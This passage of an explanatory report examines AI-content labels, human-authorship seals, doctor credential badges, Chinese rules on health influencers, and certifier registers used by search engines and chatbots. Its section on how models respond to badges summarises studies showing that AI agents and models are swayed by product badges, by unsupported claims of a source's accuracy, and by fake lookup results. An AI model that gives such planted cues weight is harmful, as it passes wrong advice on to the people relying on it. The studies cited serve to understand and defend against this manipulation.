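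People trusted the model's writing more, perhaps because it was clearer or more fluent, but they trusted answers labelled as AI less than answers labelled as human. A dishonest publisher could get both advantages by generating an article with AI and putting a professional's name on it. The experiment included no unlabelled answers, however, so it cannot show whether the AI label lowered trust or the human label raised it. It also measured trust, and more trust is an improvement only if the answers are right.

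A doctor's involvement may not restore the trust that an AI label removes. In a larger study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis and colleagues (2024) told 2,280 participants that medical advice came from a physician, from AI, or from a physician using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if AI had any part in it, and they were less willing to follow it if it came from AI. A clinic that disclosed using AI for a first draft could therefore earn less trust than a competitor that wrote worse advice without AI.

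But readers may trust AI too much when nothing warns them. Sun, Ma and colleagues cite a study in which people overtrusted AI-generated medical answers. If readers do overtrust such answers, a label that lowers their trust could bring it closer to how reliable the answers are.

### When lower trust does harm

Whether the lower trust helps depends on how often the labelled advice is right. Let *a* be the share of AI-written pages that give correct advice, and suppose that a label makes readers less likely to follow these pages by the same amount *d*, whether they are right or wrong, as Altay and Gilardi's results suggest. For every 100 labelled pages that a reader might meet, the label prevents 100*ad* readers from following correct advice and 100(1 − *a*)*d* from following wrong advice. The ratio is

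correct advice rejected ÷ wrong advice rejected = a ÷ (1 − a).

If a label makes readers reject correct and incorrect advice at the same rate, and 90% of the labeled pages are correct, readers reject nine pieces of good advice for each piece of bad advice they avoid. If 99% are correct, they reject 99. A gentler label leads readers to reject less good advice, but the ratio stays the same because they also avoid less bad advice.

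This can still be worthwhile if errors do much more harm than correct advice does good. A tenfold overdose of paracetamol can injure a child's liver, while a parent who ignores a correct dose table may only have to phone a pharmacist. But for advice on treating a blister, missing nine good answers probably does more harm than one mistake.

The calculation assumes that readers who reject a page do nothing or ask someone reliable. If they move to an unlabelled page instead, the label helps only when that page is more likely to be correct. Dolezal and colleagues' web samples gave no clear reason to expect this. A parent who leaves an AI-written page with the correct dose for a human blogger who confidently gives the wrong one is worse off because of the label.

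A notice that states what someone checked would be more useful than "AI-generated", which only gives readers a reason to hesitate. For example, "AI drafted this page and a paediatrician recalculated the doses on 3 March" gives a parent a reason to trust the dose table. Reis and colleagues' results suggest that readers might still rate the page lower because AI drafted it, so publishers should test the wording before they adopt it.

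### Content without a label

If some posts carry AI labels, readers may assume that the rest are genuine. Responding to Indicator's March audit, the computational social scientist Maurice Jakesch warned that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on trust online, IPTC reports.

The best-known evidence that warning labels change how readers judge unlabeled content comes from fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed news headlines to 5,271 people. Participants who saw warnings on some of the false headlines rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than did participants who saw no warnings. The first group apparently took a missing warning to mean that someone had checked the headline.

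A second experiment, with 1,568 people, showed that the effect is avoidable. When some true headlines carried a "verified" tag, untagged headlines no longer seemed to have passed a check, and the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. AI labels may work differently, because they only describe how someone made the content, while a warning disputes what a headline claims. Readers might take an unlabelled picture to be a real photograph without believing the caption. Any spillover from AI labels may also be smaller, since the labels had only about a third of the effect of a "false" label in Altay and Gilardi's study.

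Some added confidence in unlabelled pictures is reasonable if the platform labels reliably. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels a share *r* of these and never labels a genuine one. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated is then

(1 − r) ÷ (2 − r).

At LinkedIn's rate of 67% in March, this chance is 25%, down from the original 50%. At Instagram's rate of 14%, it is 46%, so a missing label should have given an Instagram user almost no reassurance. Both figures apply only to content from the cooperative generators in Indicator's audit. If a fake comes from a tool that adds no marks and the platform relies on marks alone, *r* is zero and a missing label is no evidence either way.

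Readers cannot know these rates because platforms do not display them next to the labels. A platform could mark pictures without provenance records "origin unknown", which would be accurate and would stop people from mistaking a missing mark for a successful check. But Feng and colleagues found that notices of incomplete provenance made some people disbelieve honest posts, and nearly every genuine photograph would get the notice because so few carry records.

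## Marks about people: human authorship and expert accountability

A publisher can mark what a person wrote or approved instead of labelling what AI made. The Authors Guild certifies that a human wrote a book. A health service could instead certify that a licensed doctor takes responsibility for a page. A page can qualify for the second kind of mark but not the first. If a paediatrician has a language model draft a page about fever and then recalculates every dose, she can honestly sign it as the responsible expert, but she cannot call it human-written.

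### A promise or a detector

The Guild's Human Authored mark relies on a signed promise. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that at the launch in early 2025, authors logged in, entered the book's details, signed a licence agreement and received a numbered mark. Nobody had to read the book. Only Guild members could apply, and only for single-author books. The Guild now also accepts books by several authors, who must all sign, and applications from non-members, who pay $10 per title and prove their identity to a verification company.

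An author who lies breaks the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. The Guild warns that damages could be significant. It expects to need at least one employee to look for misuse, and says enforcement could easily cost six figures. It would take 10,000 registrations by non-members to raise $100,000 in fees, which also have to pay for the identity checks.

The Authors Guild defends self-certification on the grounds that publishers also accept an author's signed assurance that a book is original. But a publisher can prove plagiarism by finding the copied passage. Without a reliable test for AI text, the Guild would need a witness, or a chatbot's reply left in the text by mistake, to prove that a model wrote a chapter. The Guild's limit on how many titles an author can register each year may do more to keep out mass-produced books, because the Guild can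 enforce it without proving how a book was written.

A certifier that sells detection software could test the text instead. Winston AI's *Why should I get a HUMN-1 certification for my website?* promotes a seal for websites with human-created content. The company promises owners more trust from visitors, a better search ranking and an advantage over competitors, but the page gives no error rate and no penalty for an owner who adds AI text after certification.

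A detector can flag human writing as AI-generated or miss AI writing. These errors may be one reason the estimates of AI text in the first section differ so much.

Even a low rate of false alarms makes an AI detector hard to use for a seal that covers a whole website. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 80% of AI-written ones (both rates are invented). If its errors are independent, an honest site with 200 human-written pages has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^200), so the certifier would have to tolerate a few flagged pages. If it allowed ten, an owner could replace eight of the 200 pages with AI text and usually still pass. One of those eight could be the page with the dose table.

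A dishonest owner can also run the detector before applying for the seal and reword the text until it passes. The dose table may be too short for the detector to test.

### Human writing and correct doses

The Guild's definition covers only the words on the page. An author may accept an AI tool's corrections to single words, but may not let it rewrite more than a trivial amount of text. At the launch, the Guild listed research as a permitted use of AI. An author could therefore get the wrong dose for a medicine from a chatbot, repeat it in their own words and still qualify for the mark.

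A human-authorship mark is evidence of accuracy only if human-written pages are right more often than AI-written ones. The web samples described in the first section gave no clear sign that they are. The Guild's identity checks and yearly limit might still help by deterring mass production, but a certifier could apply both to every applicant, whether or not they used AI.

Readers may give a human-authorship mark more weight than it deserves, since Sun, Ma and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they were labeled as human, even if the label was false. The mark is better suited to novels, because many readers care whether a person wrote a novel, apart from whether its content is reliable.

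### A name, a licence and a penalty

Proposals for expert marks differ in how much the expert stands to lose.

| | What someone checks | What can happen after a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed name | Nothing | The site's owner deletes the name or invents another |
| Checked credential | The doctor's licence | The doctor keeps the badge while the licence is valid |
| Liability | The licence, and who approved this page | A regulator, employer or court can penalise the doctor |

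HONcode required only the first. According to Geels and colleagues, people on social media usually describe their own qualifications in their account biography, but earlier research found that readers rarely use it. They proposed testing badges for verified credentials, and one of them had already helped build a working system for Twitter. Phone apps that store verified degrees and licences could supply the proof. YouTube already labels some health channels by their owners' credentials (see the next section).

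Liability gives the expert a reason to check the page. Let *e* be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, *q* the chance that a recheck finds it, *p* the chance that a published error leads to a penalty, and *L* the cost of that penalty to the doctor. If a recheck costs *c*, self-interest alone justifies it when

e × q × p × L > c.

Suppose, with invented values, that *e* is 1%, *q* is 90%, *L* is $200,000 and *c* is $50. If 5% of published errors lead to a penalty, the recheck saves the doctor $90 on average, which is more than the $50 it costs. If only 2% do, it saves $36 and isn't worth doing. A harsh penalty that regulators almost never impose may therefore have little effect on whether doctors recheck, though many would check the page anyway.

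Liability can also reduce adverse selection. A certifier's fee is the same for careful and careless doctors. But if a careful doctor makes a serious error on one page in a thousand and a careless one on one page in twenty, the careless doctor's expected penalties per signed page are 50 times as high. This gives careless doctors more reason not to sign, but only if they know they are careless.

Lawsuits are probably a weaker threat than regulators for general health information. In many countries, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care. Someone who read a dose on a web page may never have had any contact with the page's author.

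Regulators can act even when no patient is involved. 王 (2026), in *青蜂侠曝光“百万粉丝医生换话术推同一款处方药”，官方通报*, describes a case that China's regulator of traditional medicine made public on 31 August 2026. Journalists had exposed doctors with huge online followings for all recommending the same prescription drug, a "detoxifying" granule. The regulator largely confirmed the story and counted 27 doctors at 22 institutions. It asked the internet regulator to remove the videos and told the institutions to inspect their staff's accounts, while provincial authorities handled the individual cases. The report mentions no penalty for any of the doctors.

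The doctors' offence was improper promotion, and the regulator did not rule on whether their medical claims were accurate. All 27 worked as doctors, so each would presumably have passed a licence check and received a badge. The investigation began with reporters, which suggests that *p* depends heavily on whether anyone outside the regulator is watching.

### Badges on coffee and grocery bills

Even an accurate credential badge can mislead readers if they apply it to the wrong claims. Geels and colleagues tested this in two preregistered online experiments with UK residents.

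In August 2021, 525 people each saw one tweet by an invented author. It claimed either that drinking four or more cups of coffee a day raises the risk of a heart disease, or that cattle disease would push up grocery bills by 12%. The author had no badge, an identity badge, or a credential badge confirming employment at University College Hospital. Participants rated how credible the author and the message were, and how likely they were to share the tweet. The researchers then explained what the badges meant, showed the tweet again and repeated the questions.

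The second experiment, in December 2022, had 491 participants after exclusions, out of 590 recruited. It used a generic social media post instead of a tweet, and replaced the grocery claim with one about cyberattacks on connected cars. It also tested a signature below the post confirming the author's medical expertise, in the hope that readers would compare that expertise with the topic they had just read about.

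The table shows how much each mark changed the message's credibility, compared with the same post without a mark, on a standardised scale. The researchers accepted an effect only if the whole 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, was outside −0.1 to 0.1. Asterisks indicate the effects that met this criterion.

| Experiment and mark | Topic of the post | At first sight | After the explanation |
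|---|---|---|---|
| First: identity badge | Coffee and the heart | 0.73* | 1.65* |
| First: identity badge | Grocery bills | −0.03 | 0.86* |
| First: hospital badge | Coffee and the heart | 1.00* | 3.01* |
| First: hospital badge | Grocery bills | 0.68* | 2.66* |
| Second: identity badge | Stroke prevention | −0.24 | 1.13* |
| Second: identity badge | Connected cars | −0.20 | 1.21* |
| Second: medical badge | Stroke prevention | 0.09 | 2.01* |
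| Second: medical badge | Connected cars | 0.24 | 1.62* |
| Second: medical signature | Stroke prevention | 0.61 | 2.00* |
| Second: medical signature | Connected cars | −0.32 | 0.52 |

(The interval printed for the hospital badge on grocery bills after the explanation runs from 1.54 to 2.66, so its estimate of 2.66 is probably a misprint. Even the low end would be a clear effect.)

First reactions to the marks differed between the two experiments. Both badges made the coffee claim more believable in the first, but no mark had a clear effect on the message in the second. That inconclusive result does not show that the marks had no effect. Twitter had begun selling its blue check a few weeks before the second experiment, which may have changed how people saw badges. Few people looked closely at the badge in the first experiment, and only 38.5% correctly recalled which one they had seen.

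After the explanation, participants made two errors. They took a verified identity as a reason to believe the message, although knowing a stranger's real name doesn't show whether that person is right about coffee or car security. They also found messages from a medical source more credible even when the topic was unrelated to medicine, which the researchers call the "virtual lab coat effect". The hospital badge confirmed only where the author worked, so the author may have had no medical training.

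The coffee claim was also false, a problem the researchers acknowledged and corrected for the second experiment. So it seemed at first that a hospital badge had made people more inclined to believe and share a false health claim.

The signature did somewhat better. After the explanation, it clearly raised the credibility of the medical post but had no clear effect on the post about cars. The researchers suggest that people may have read it more carefully because it was new, in which case the advantage could fade as people get used to it.

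The results after the explanation are exploratory, and participants who had just learned what a badge meant may have felt they ought to use it. In the second experiment, much of the difference came from lower ratings for posts without a badge, so explaining the badges may have taught people to distrust everyone who lacked one. Neither experiment compared true and false versions of the same claim, so they cannot show whether the badges helped people tell true claims from false ones.

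Geels and colleagues took their first pair of tweets from an experiment by Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (2019). The earlier team found little or no effect of identity badges and concluded that users generally understand them. Geels and colleagues object that this team measured credibility by whether people would act on or share a tweet. People may believe a post they would never share. They add that the earlier statistics could not distinguish between no effect and an effect the study failed to detect. These are good objections, but the second experiment also found no clear effect of identity badges at first sight, so the disagreement is mainly about what happens on Twitter.

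### China's qualification rules

China requires many people to pass a credential check before giving health advice online. Times Higher Education's *Influencers told to prove credentials in ‘rare win for expertise’* (2025) was among many reports of a new law that made influencers prove their qualifications from October 2025. *China is going after fake expert influencers* (Gioino, 2026) repeated the claim six months later, citing fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

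There was no such law. *No new Chinese law on influencers; livestream regulations took effect in 2022* (2025), by the Hong Kong fact-checking project Annie Lab, traces the story to a June 2022 code of conduct for online presenters. Article 13 requires livestreamers to have relevant professional qualifications for content that demands a high level of expertise, such as medicine, finance, law and education. Platforms must review the qualifications and keep records. The code does not require a university degree or set fines, but regulators can ban repeat offenders from broadcasting and blacklist them.

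Platforms decide what proof of expertise to accept, and some are strict. WeChat requires anyone registering an account as a doctor or nurse to show that they work at a hospital in China's highest tier, which would exclude a competent doctor at a village clinic.

In August 2025, four government agencies issued a notice setting a stricter rule for health content. It covers text and pictures as well as video from "self-media", which *Self-media accounts rule announced* (Cao, 2023) defines as accounts that publish information without being run or approved by the government. *China steps up supervision over online health science popularization* (Wang, 2025) reports that platforms must check medical licences or proof of employment. Account holders should work at a medical institution, medical school or pharmaceutical research institute. Existing accounts had two months to comply after being notified,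 and new ones must wait for approval before they post health content.

The notice also requires accounts to name their sources and disclose AI use, and bans advertisements for drugs, medical devices and health foods. 新华社 (2025) reported that platforms must make account holders responsible for whether their medical information is true and scientifically sound. On paper, the notice combines a checked credential with liability.

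The check is compulsory, so careless doctors cannot opt out as they could with a voluntary seal. But the check does not ensure good content. Fudan Development Institute's *How to Make Medical Science Popularization More "Reliable"* (2025) summarises an analysis of 14,706 Chinese doctors' accounts and more than 150,000 videos. Heads of department made up 78.9% of the doctors, yet the researchers found repetitive and vulgar content, confusing jargon and risks from AI-generated material. The summary does not include the number of videos that gave wrong advice.

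Later campaigns also indicate that platforms had not solved the problem. In June 2026 the internet regulator began a three-month campaign against misleading account names. 新华网's *关于开展“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动的通知* (2026) lists accounts that claimed unverified professional titles or showed medical clothing in their profile pictures, sellers of verification badges, and people who used false papers to get verified. First-time offenders who had not verified their qualifications would get a reminder, while impostors could face a deadline to correct the account, a posting ban or account closure.

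### Who counts as qualified

Academics disagree about restricting speech in this way. Rituparna Patgiri, a sociologist in India, told Times Higher Education that checking qualifications could slow misinformation, because influencers' claims spread quickly and nobody checks them. Theodore Jun Yoo, a historian in South Korea, worried about who decides what counts as "qualified" and said such rules could become a way to control public debate. *Who Gets to Speak Online?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, accepts that China is targeting real harms but raises similar questions about power and free expression. Both articles treated the misreported law as real, but the objections apply equally to the August notice.

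Other Chinese rules support this concern. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the same internet regulator has banned "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information". *Prohibit these 10 types of behavior* (GMT8 Press, 2025) reports that health workers are prohibited from posting content that damages the image of the health industry. A doctor who posts accurate evidence of unsafe care at a hospital could break that rule.

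Tying certificates to employment adds to the pressure, because a doctor who needs a hospital's certificate to post has a reason not to criticise the hospital. It also makes it hard for retired doctors, or patients who know a rare disease well, to take part. A voluntary badge avoids most of these problems because people without one can still speak, but it again lets people choose whether to apply. A country that wants liability without prior approval could let anyone publish and penalise only doctors who sign dangerous advice.

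### Fake doctors and a licence register

AI has made doctors easier to impersonate. In November 2026 China's internet regulator began a two-month campaign against health rumours. 新华网's *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·整治科普健康类网络谣言”专项行动* (2026) describes people who use AI to copy well-known experts' faces and voices, then spread false advice or sell products in their names. Others pose as medical staff, invent titles such as "national first-class nutritionist", or keep a verified hospital title after leaving the job. The announcement names no victims and gives no count. Annie Lab reports that in October 2025 Beijing's internet regulator told platforms to block accounts posing as doctors, lawyers or financial experts, and published their names.

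A signature tied to the official register of doctors would make some of these frauds harder. It would work like the signatures in Content Credentials, except that the register would confirm that the key belongs to a licensed doctor. Software would check whether the licence was still valid. The doctor would then find it hard to deny having approved the dose table.

| Fraud | Would the signature stop it? |
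|---|---|
| An invented doctor or medical reviewer | Yes, if the platform requires a signature |
| An AI copy of a real doctor's face and voice | Yes, on the same condition, because the fraudster lacks the doctor's key |
| A former employee who keeps a hospital's title | Only if the register also tracks employment |
| A real doctor who lends or sells the key | No, until someone reports it |
| A licence obtained with forged papers | No |
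| A licensed doctor who secretly promotes a drug | No, but it would help prove who did it |

The condition in the first two rows matters because an impostor could otherwise post without a signature. Platforms could refuse to show a doctor's title on any account that has not proved control of a registered key. The November campaign already moves in this direction. Under its rules, accounts may not hint at a medical title in their biographies, and platforms must display checked qualifications clearly. But a video can show a famous doctor's face without any title, so platforms would also need to detect AI copies, which the regulator asks them to do.

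Forged licences are harder to deal with, because the signature would make them look more trustworthy. 中华网's *不学医能拿医师证 曝光后仍营业 保过承诺引质疑* (2026) describes firms that offer to get people without medical training licensed for 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. They sell forged education and work records, and one salesperson claimed the records would appear in the official electronic register. The article does not confirm that anyone got into the register this way, so the claim may be a sales pitch. The authorities investigated after journalists exposed the trade in June 2026, but some firms were still operating months later and told customers they had been through an inspection.

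## Seals read by search engines, platforms and chatbots

A register of certified sites protects only the people who consult it, and few readers do. Software could check every page. A seal might therefore help people who never see it, if search engines, video platforms or chatbots used it to choose what to show them. That would take four steps:

1. The certifier publishes a register of certified web addresses in a format that software can read.
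2. The platform downloads the register, or queries it whenever a page claims to have the seal.
3. The platform ranks certified pages higher, recommends them more often, or lets its chatbot draw on them first.
4. A parent who searches for "fever in infants" gets a different page from the one they would have got before.

*Certificates and the Security of Digital Health Information* (Jungbauer and Luidold, 2025) outlines an untested system of this kind for health sites. Publishers would describe their certificate in the page's code with Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that search engines can read, and Google could then check the claim with the certifier. This check is essential because a dishonest site owner can copy the code as easily as a logo.

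If the platform always makes that check, copied seals stop working, and withdrawn seals stop working the next time the platform reads the register. But the check doesn't correct the certifier's mistakes. If a search engine in the poorer of the two invented webs put a typical sealed page at the top instead of an unsealed one, people who clicked it would be about six times as likely to reach a reliable page, but almost two thirds would still reach an unreliable one.

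A search engine also has information that a reader doesn't, such as how many other sites link to a page. The seal improves the ranking only if it separates good pages from bad ones that the engine would otherwise rank alike, so certifying a national health service that already comes first, for example, doesn't improve it.

### Certificates in search of a platform

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, designed its InfoCure certificate mainly for machines. It announced it in October 2025 with Austria's public health institute and Careum, a Swiss foundation. Like PIF TICK, InfoCure will certify publishers rather than individual pages. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *InfoCure Certification for Trustworthy Providers of Digital Health Information* describes an audit with minimum criteria and optional criteria for excellence, so a platform would learn more than whether a publisher passed. Search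 engines could use the results in their rankings, and AI companies could use them to choose training data or live sources for chatbot answers.

InfoCure is still in development, and the foundation has not named any platform that has agreed to use it. An international commission is working out the indicators and plans to report in mid-2027.

The foundation bases its case for the scheme partly on a survey, summarised in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Germans would value more trustworthy online health information* (2025). Of people who look up health topics on social media, 59% felt that they frequently or occasionally got incorrect information. The figure was 47% for search engines, 41% for AI chatbots and 26% for health portals. The survey measured people's impressions, so it would have missed false answers that they believed.

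News publishers have had a similar certificate for longer. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders started the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), whose standard dates from 2019. According to the JTI's *FAQ*, an outlet first assesses itself against 130 criteria, on matters such as ownership, corrections and fact-checking procedures, and publishes its answers. It can then hire an outside auditor, but nobody judges individual articles. The certificate lasts two years, with a surveillance audit partway through.

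The outlet pays the auditor and can choose a different one at renewal. Factories in Gujarat had much the same freedom when their auditors were falsely reporting compliance. JTI's auditors must be accredited under an international standard, but Gujarat's regulator had also vetted the auditors there.

More than 1,500 outlets in 85 countries use the standard to assess themselves, according to the Journalism Trust Initiative, which also offers platforms a direct data feed. Platforms have been slower to adopt it. In Reporters Without Borders' *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants* (2025), the outlets asked platforms to build the certificate into their algorithms and complained that its potential "remains largely untapped". The Trust Project, a comparable scheme, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Google, Facebook and Bing use its machine-readable indicators to find,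 display or label trustworthy news. This is the project's own account, and there appear to be no published figures on how many readers either scheme has sent to better sources.

A Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) certificate may bring legal benefits even if no algorithm uses it. The JTI says that the European Media Freedom Act mentions it in the preamble, and that large platforms must give certified outlets notice and a fast appeal when restricting the outlets' content. This protection helps most the outlets whose posts platforms often take down. Auditors will have to tell which of these outlets are victims of bad moderation and which are not.

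### YouTube's health shelf

YouTube already changes which videos and notices people see based on who published a video. A search for a health condition may bring up a shelf of videos from sources YouTube considers high quality, and a notice below a video may describe its source. In eleven countries, a search about an emergency such as choking may also show a first-aid shelf at the top of the results.

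The principles behind these features come from the National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, a 2021 project that YouTube sponsored. Its expert group proposed that credible sources should be science-based, limit conflicts of interest and bias, and be open about their errors and limitations. The experts thought vetting every publisher was infeasible as a first step, and suggested that platforms instead start by presuming the credibility of government agencies, established medical journals, and accredited bodies such as hospitals and universities.

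This reuses checks made for another purpose. The experts acknowledged that a hospital's accreditation covers its patient care, not its videos. They called a source's credibility "at most, an indicator of information quality" and wanted platforms to assess the content too. They also advised against labelling sources "credible", preferring plain descriptions such as "Accredited Health Care Organization". YouTube's notices broadly follow that advice. The shelf promotes credible sources, but the experts took no position on whether platforms should do this.

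*The Quality of MitraClip™ Content on YouTube* (Nus, Sledge and colleagues, 2023) compared labelled and unlabelled videos about a heart-valve device. The nine labelled videos averaged 4.11 out of 5 for quality and the 23 others 3.12, a statistically significant difference. Three medical students rated the videos for clear aims, reliable sources, balance, further reading and admitted uncertainty, so the scores measured good practice more than accuracy.

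Labelled videos did not get significantly more views per day (P=.56), but the study could hardly have detected an effect. The researchers date the labels to January 2021 and collected their data that November. The average video was four and a half years old by then, so it had been online for most of that time without a label. Corey Basch, a public health researcher who doubted the whole approach, told Scientific American that official organisations' videos tend to get far fewer views than those of creators whom communities on the platform trust.

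YouTube also lets individual health professionals apply for its features, but their credentials are a poor guide to how well they support their claims. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality of Evidence of and Engagement With Video Medical Claims*, examined 309 popular videos on cancer and diabetes by doctors, pharmacists and other professionals. In 62.5% of them, the main claim rested on anecdote or had no support, so viewers had little reason to believe it even if it was true. Only 19.7% relied on the strongest evidence, such as systematic reviews or clinical guidelines.

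The team also scored each video on four proxy criteria: authorship, sources, disclosure and date. The scores did not differ significantly between videos with strong and weak evidence. An algorithm that promoted videos for meeting these criteria would have done little to favour better-supported claims.

### What chatbots already cite

Chatbots tend to cite well-known institutions even without a register. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), ChatGPT answered 100 randomly chosen consumer health questions, and more than 75% of the sources it cited were established ones, such as the Mayo Clinic, the UK's National Health Service and Wikipedia. Wikipedia has no medical certifier, so "established" here partly means well known. A register would make the most difference for the remaining sources, where it could help a chatbot tell a careful small clinic from a supplement seller.

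A register probably belongs in the search system around the model. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health answers from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, points out that such products combine a model with separate systems that retrieve, select and cite sources. A company could therefore filter sources by certificate without retraining the model.

An AI-generated answer can be wrong even when its source is good. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, cites earlier audits of these answers. In one audit of non-medical questions, the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims. In another, most overviews about pregnancy and baby care left out basic medical safeguards. People who get an overview are also less likely to click on search results and rarely check its sources. If a chatbot took its answer from the fever page with the misplaced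 decimal point, parents would get the wrong dose without seeing the page.

*Does the Citation Matter?* covers 3,611 health questions and uses HONcode's principles as one measure of source quality. Researchers thus still use the code after the end of the seal, although Walji and colleagues found that similar criteria did not identify sites with harmful statements. *Does the Citation Matter?* also grades Google's answers against checklists written by physicians, a more direct test of what readers receive.

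### How models respond to badges

A chatbot or shopping agent might read a seal on the page instead of checking a register. In experiments, models respond to such cues, sometimes strongly.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how product badges affect an AI agent's choices. The researchers fitted a model in which each feature of a product adds to or subtracts from its appeal. In the August 2025 tests, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.897, and the natural logarithm of the price had a coefficient of −2.190. For two otherwise identical products, the badge therefore multiplied the odds of a choice by e^1.897, or 6.7. It could also make up for a price *k* times as high, where

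1.897 = 2.190 × ln k, so k ≈ 2.4.

By September the badge could offset a price three times as high. A "sponsored" tag lowered a product's odds of selection by about a fifth, so the agent did not treat every badge as a recommendation. When the researchers told the agent to ignore a product's position on the page and prioritise price, the badge offset a price difference of only about 4%.

False cues can also influence models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers gave models a question with a wrong answer from some source, and varied a sentence about how often that source had been right before. Models adopted the wrong answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher. Trusting a source with a good record is sensible, but the only evidence of this record was one unsupported sentence. Any website could publish a similar sentence about its medical reviewers.

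Models were especially likely to follow a wrong answer that appeared to be the official result of a lookup tool. This suggests that a system would be safer if the platform's own software queried the certifier's register and passed the result to the model, which would probably give it a lot of weight. The platform could also tell the model to disregard seals on the page. But the weight models give to lookup results also makes an error in the register more dangerous.

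Instructions have reduced models' reliance on another cue, the name of a news outlet. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested models that can read both text and images, and found that an outlet's reputation could override the evidence in the article. Telling the models to weigh only the evidence and ignore the publisher shrank this override by 89% and more than doubled their sensitivity to the content. So the models could judge the articles partly on their merits, but did so much less when they could rely on a familiar name.

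*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar gap between what models can do and what they do by default. It tested six models on claims backed by fabricated, impossible statistics. All six reliably spotted the faulty method when they reviewed one claim on its own. When they chose the most credible of four sources, they picked the one with the impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% when that source gave minimal detail instead.

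A chatbot that compares several search results is in much the same position as those models. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) cautions that a model's sensitivity to signs of credibility does not show that its judgments are correct.

### Gatekeepers and small publishers

A certifier whose register affects search rankings has more power than one whose logo readers can ignore. A publisher that drops from third place to thirtieth may never learn why, whereas it would know if it had lost a seal. Readers can't object either, because they don't see the pages they missed. The National Academy's experts wanted platforms to publish their criteria and make any loss of status visible. They also suggested handing quality checks to an independent body that no platform funds alone. A platform could go further by using several certifiers and showing readers which one influenced a result.

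Small publishers may lose out even if every certifier is fair. When YouTube introduced its health notices in the UK, it invited only NHS organisations to certify themselves, according to an older version of its help page. An independent doctor with accurate videos could not have qualified. The National Academy of Medicine later extended its work to individuals, companies and non-accredited charities, and YouTube now accepts applications from individuals. InfoCure's planners promise tiered fees and a largely automated process. Automation would keep costs down but could make it easier to pass the audit with generated documents.

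Certifiers also have to understand publishers in other languages and legal systems. InfoCure plans to use national contact points for this. JTI's supporters already include small outlets such as Ohangwena Community Radio in Namibia, which signed the open letter, so an international scheme can attract more than large Western publishers. It is harder to say whether chatbots would find certified sources in smaller languages, because the auditors in *Sources of Truth* asked 20 questions in English but only three in each of the six other languages.

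### NewsGuard and the FTC

Governments may pressure a rater whose judgments affect traffic or money. NewsGuard's ratings had no measurable effect on the average reader's news diet, but the company also sells them to advertisers who want to avoid unreliable sites. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later chaired the FTC, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the company's records, including its methods, communications and the names of the outlets it had rated. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before it sued in February 2026, alleging retaliation for its journalism.

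The FTC (2025) also restricted NewsGuard's potential customers. As a condition of a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, it barred Omnicom from withholding advertising because of a publisher's political or ideological viewpoint, unless an advertiser specifically asks for this. NewsGuard argues that the order effectively stops Omnicom from using its ratings.

In April 2026 the FTC reached a broader settlement with three other advertising companies. It bars them from directing clients' money according to publishers' "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly requests it. That is close to what JTI certifies, so the settlement could also limit the use of JTI's certificate.

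The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlement had resolved the matter. It also dropped similar demands to two other groups that track misinformation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The agency says it was investigating collusion between advertisers and denies retaliating. A judge refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm, but does not mention a ruling.

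Whoever wins, the dispute shows how expensive such pressure can be. HON could not afford to keep its service running, let alone to produce 41,000 pages for a regulator. A certifier with offices in several countries might be harder to silence, but InfoCure also has ties to governments through its Austrian partner, a national institute, and its patron, a German federal commissioner.

The sources themselves can also come under pressure. The National Academy's experts noted that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had removed guidance after allegations of political pressure on its staff. A platform that automatically promotes government agencies would promote the altered guidance.

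As a safeguard, a platform could let users choose a certifier and apply its ratings only at their request, similar to the exception in the FTC's orders. This would leave the decision with users, but many would never change the default.

### Having AI check the claims

AI could also check what a page claims instead of who published it. Pakenham-Walsh (2025), in *Chat GPT (31) Differentiating reliable inforamtion from misinformation (4)*, suggests that certifiers could examine how publishers produce their information while AI assesses the content, and that AI might gradually replace the certifiers. Jungbauer and Luidold, however, write that algorithms can compare medical content with existing databases but that machines alone cannot judge medical accuracy. They recommend combining software with human experts.

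Kang and colleagues' method shows what a thorough check involves. Two researchers identified each video's main claim, looked up any source it cited, and checked whether the source supported the claim. If the video cited nothing specific, they searched medical databases and guidelines for the best available evidence. A language model with access to the same databases could attempt each step.

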